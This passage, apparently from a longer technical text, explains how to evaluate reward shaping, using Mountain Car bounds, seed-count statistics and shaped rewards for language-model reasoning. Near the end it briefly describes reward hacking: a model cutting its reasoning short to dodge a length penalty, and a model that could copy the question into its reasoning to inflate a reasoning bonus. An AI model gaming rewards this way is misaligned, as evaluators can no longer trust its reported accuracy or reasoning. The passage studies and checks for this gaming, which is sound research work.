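Picking the checkpoint with the highest estimated unshaped return introduces a smaller error. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 2, the highest estimate will on average be about 3.7 too high. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of episodes and reporting its return on another avoids this bias. The unshaped baseline should be selected and evaluated the same way, because otherwise the selection alone gives the shaped agent an advantage.

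### How much shaping can explain in Mountain Car

For a potential that never decreases, shaping can cost the shaped optimum at most γᴺ(sup φ − φ), as derived earlier. To use this, the evaluator needs the ceiling of φ, which in Mountain Car follows from the size of the track. In the standard version, documented in Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car*, positions range from −1.2 to 0.6 and the lowest point is near −0.5. The car can therefore be at most 1.1 from the lowest point, and with a scale of 10 the potential cannot exceed 11. Since 0.99²⁰⁰ is about 0.134, the bound is

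0.134 × 11 ≈ 1.5

from the first training step on. A full episode of −1 rewards has a discounted return of about −87, so shaping accounts for less than 2% of that.

On its last move, the car can pass the flag at 0.5 by up to 0.07, its top speed per step. The earlier estimate of 1.3 ignored this overshoot. Including it raises the greatest possible displacement to 1.07 and the bound to about 1.4. Using the track limit of 1.1 instead is slightly too generous but avoids having to account for the overshoot. Lidayan and colleagues used a different implementation, Gymnax, so anyone repeating their experiment should check the limits in its code.

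The bound tightens as the recorded displacement grows:

| Smoothed greatest displacement | φ | Bound on the shaping part of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 0.13 |

Lidayan and colleagues ran 16 copies of the environment in parallel, each with its own record, and plotted the mean of the 16 records. The bound should also use this mean, because one policy trains on all the copies.

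A small bound on the loss in discounted return can still allow an important failure. A car that reaches the flag at step 190 has a discounted return only 1.4 higher than a car that never reaches it. So if the fastest possible drive took 190 steps, the bound of 1.5 would not rule out a policy that is optimal under the shaped reward but never reaches the flag.

The bound also excludes the learner's error, which can be far larger. If the quickest drive takes 100 steps, its discounted return is about −63, and a policy that never reaches the flag has a gap of about 23. Shaping can account for at most 1.5 of this, so the learner is at least 21.5 short of the shaped optimum. Redesigning the potential to remove the remaining bias would waste effort here, although a different potential might help the agent learn.

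### What a plateau proves

Suppose the car keeps hitting the wall at the left end of the track, 0.7 from the lowest point, but has not yet gone that far up the right slope. The potential stays at 7, perhaps for thousands of episodes, until the car goes farther than 0.7 on the right. Until then, the curve looks the same as if the potential had permanently stopped rising, so no finite run is enough to identify H, the training step in the eventual guarantee. But the ceiling still limits the shaping part of the gap to 0.134 × (11 − 7), or about 0.5, whether or not φ rises again.

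More test episodes don't remove the uncertainty about H. If an evaluator runs a frozen policy for 300 episodes and φ never rises, that is good statistical evidence that the policy raises φ in at most about 1% of episodes. It is not evidence about the shaped optimum, which may go directly to a place the learned policy never visits.

The evaluator should therefore work out the ceiling before training starts. If φ is the number of states visited in an unmapped world, the ceiling may be unknown, in which case a plateau in φ gives no bound.

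When the unshaped return plateaus, meaning that recent updates have not changed it by more than the noise, the policy may be optimal, the shaping may favour a worse one, or the learner may be stuck. Finding a better policy from any source rules out the first explanation. If a hand-written controller for Mountain Car has a discounted return 5 higher than the learned policy's, the learned policy's gap to the optimal return is at least 5, and at least 3.5 of that is learner error. Without a known best return, failing to find a better policy does not prove that the gap is zero.

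### The final policy, the cost of training and the value of more

An evaluator may want to know whether the final policy is good, how much the agent lost while learning, or whether further training would help. Each calls for its own measurement:

| Question | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final policy good? | unshaped return of the frozen policy on fresh episodes | an agent trained without shaping, and the best known return |
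| How much was lost on the way? | unshaped return of the training episodes, including exploration | the unshaped agent over the same number of steps |
| Would more training help? | unshaped return after training further from the same checkpoint, once with shaping and once without | the checkpoint itself |

An agent can reach a good final policy after many failures during training, so the first two measurements may favour different methods. Only the final policy may matter for a simulated car, but a physical robot that falls over a thousand times while learning needs repairs.

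*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends plotting performance against steps of interaction rather than episodes, so that agents are compared after the same amount of experience. In Mountain Car, 1,000 episodes take 200,000 steps for a car that never reaches the flag and 100,000 for one that always reaches it at step 100. Total task reward over training can't distinguish agents trained for the same number of steps there, because every step has a reward of −1. The evaluator could count arrivals at the flag instead.

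The two continuations are a better guide to the value of more training than the slope of the old curve. If the task return falls with shaping and rises without it, the shaping is now harmful. If both stay flat, the agent may be at the optimum or stuck, and it could still improve later. The continuation without shaping must also run long enough for the agent to unlearn old value estimates.

### How many runs

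More test episodes give a more precise estimate of one policy's return, but they don't show what another training run would produce. Suppose five runs of the same method end with returns of −110, −110, −110, −110 and −200. The mean is −128, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −178 to −78. The upper end is higher than any of the five returns, and neither the mean nor the interval shows that one run in five failed completely.

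*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* therefore suggests plotting individual runs. It also distinguishes confidence intervals, which describe uncertainty about the mean, from tolerance intervals, which describe the range in which most individual agents fall. A designer who will train one agent and use it needs a tolerance interval.

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measured how confidence intervals shrink with more seeds, using 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. The half-width of the interval was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and more seeds narrowed it only slightly. On two of the tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 because the first runs happened to give similar results.

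A narrow interval can also be wrong. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, tested how often intervals computed by resampling the runs contain the true value. It concludes that comparing algorithms across several environments requires at least 100 seeds per algorithm and environment. Five seeds may therefore produce a stable-looking interval yet be far too few to rank algorithms reliably. The shaping experiments described earlier used 5 to 50 runs per condition, which is enough to detect an agent that avoids the flag altogether but not a difference of a few steps.

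### What current practice covers

In his 2026 review, Bahrpeyma proposes a reporting standard for shaping that changes during training. Under this standard, researchers should report performance under the task reward throughout training, and report the shaped return separately if they report it at all. They should compare the new method with no shaping, with the best available fixed potential and with a version of itself with adaptation switched off. They should also give all methods a similar tuning budget, test a deliberately misleading signal and describe how they handled replay buffers and terminal states.

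Nobody knows how many published studies meet this standard, because Bahrpeyma proposes it for future work and did not check existing papers against it. The Mountain Car experiment meets much of it. It has an unshaped baseline, a fixed potential and separate curves for shaped and unshaped return, but no misleading potential. We would learn little from comparing its results with and without adaptation. If the greatest displacement never changed, every state would have the same potential, and, with the correction for early endings, the shaping would no longer favour any policy. That comparison suits potentials that differ between states and that the designer revises during training.

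*CRAX* provides some support for the requirement that tuning budgets be similar. On one task, lowering one PPO setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, moving them ahead of a fourth method that had been beating them. A shaped agent could likewise beat an unshaped one only because its settings were better tuned.

Bahrpeyma also recommends testing for profitable cycles and for potentials left over at the end of an episode. For potential-based shaping, the evaluator can log each shaping term as the agent receives it and add up the discounted terms for each episode. If the terminal potential is zero, the total must be −φ(s₀). Any other total points to a bug, such as a state's potential changing between the agent's arrival and departure. The check does not cover rewards that a learner recomputes later from its replay buffer.

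### Auxiliary rewards for language models

Developers often train language models on a reward for correct final answers. This gives the model an explicit task reward, which an evaluator can measure separately from any rewards added to it. For models trained only on human preferences, Bahrpeyma recommends using held-out human judgement or another independent evaluator.

*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) adds a potential-based shaping term to the reward for correct answers to mathematics problems. Each chain of reasoning is cut into segments, and at each boundary the model tries several times to answer straight away. The potential is the share of these attempts that are correct. The shaping term has the usual form, except that the discount factor falls from 1 towards 0.9 as a segment gets longer. This penalises long-winded reasoning but breaks the exact guarantee. Ai and colleagues accept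 this loss because they want shorter answers.

They report accuracy and length separately, averaged over five benchmarks, alongside a baseline trained only on correct answers. Length is in tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time:

| Model | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, SHAPE | Tokens, baseline | Tokens, SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1% | 54.7% | 6,111 | 4,165 |
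| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6% | 59.4% | 5,416 | 3,765 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 77.5% | 9,650 | 7,404 |

Accuracy rose for every model on every benchmark, which is better evidence than any single gain. But the table compares whole methods, and SHAPE also changes how credit is divided among tokens, so the gains may not all come from the shaping term.

Ai and colleagues prove that every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one when the shaping term's weight is below 0.5. The policy with the highest average score may still not be the most accurate. Suppose a long correct answer scores 0.97, a short correct answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. A policy that gives short answers and is right 88% of the time then scores 0.88, which beats the score of about 0.87 for a policy that gives long answers and is right 90% of the time. When Ai and colleagues lowered the floor of the discount factor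 from 0.9 to 0.7, answers on one benchmark became a quarter shorter still, but performance collapsed. They think the model was cutting its reasoning short to avoid the penalty.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, added a reward for the quality of the reasoning. One version rewards reasoning that lets a second model work out the answer without seeing the question. Another rewards reasoning that the answer depends on, which they measure by cutting the reasoning off early and checking how much the probability of the answer changes.

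No theorem guarantees that shaping preserves accuracy here. The first bonus is 0 or 1 per answer with a weight of 1, and the reward for correctness also lies between 0 and 1. A wrong answer with clear reasoning can therefore score as much as a correct answer with unclear reasoning, and the general bound based on the bonus's size allows accuracy to fall to zero. Yu and colleagues therefore had to measure accuracy separately. It stayed close to that of models trained on correctness alone, while both measures of reasoning improved.

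A model could exploit the bonus by copying the question into its reasoning to make the reasoning look self-contained. To check for this, the same reasoning was scored again after paraphrases of the question were removed. The scores still improved over training.

In one plot by Yu and colleagues, the model trained on correctness alone seems slightly more accurate at the end, but they concluded from further experiments that this difference was not robust. A claim that accuracy is unharmed would be easier to judge if the smallest loss that matters were fixed in advance. If that loss is two percentage points, the confidence interval for the difference in accuracy has to exclude a loss that large.
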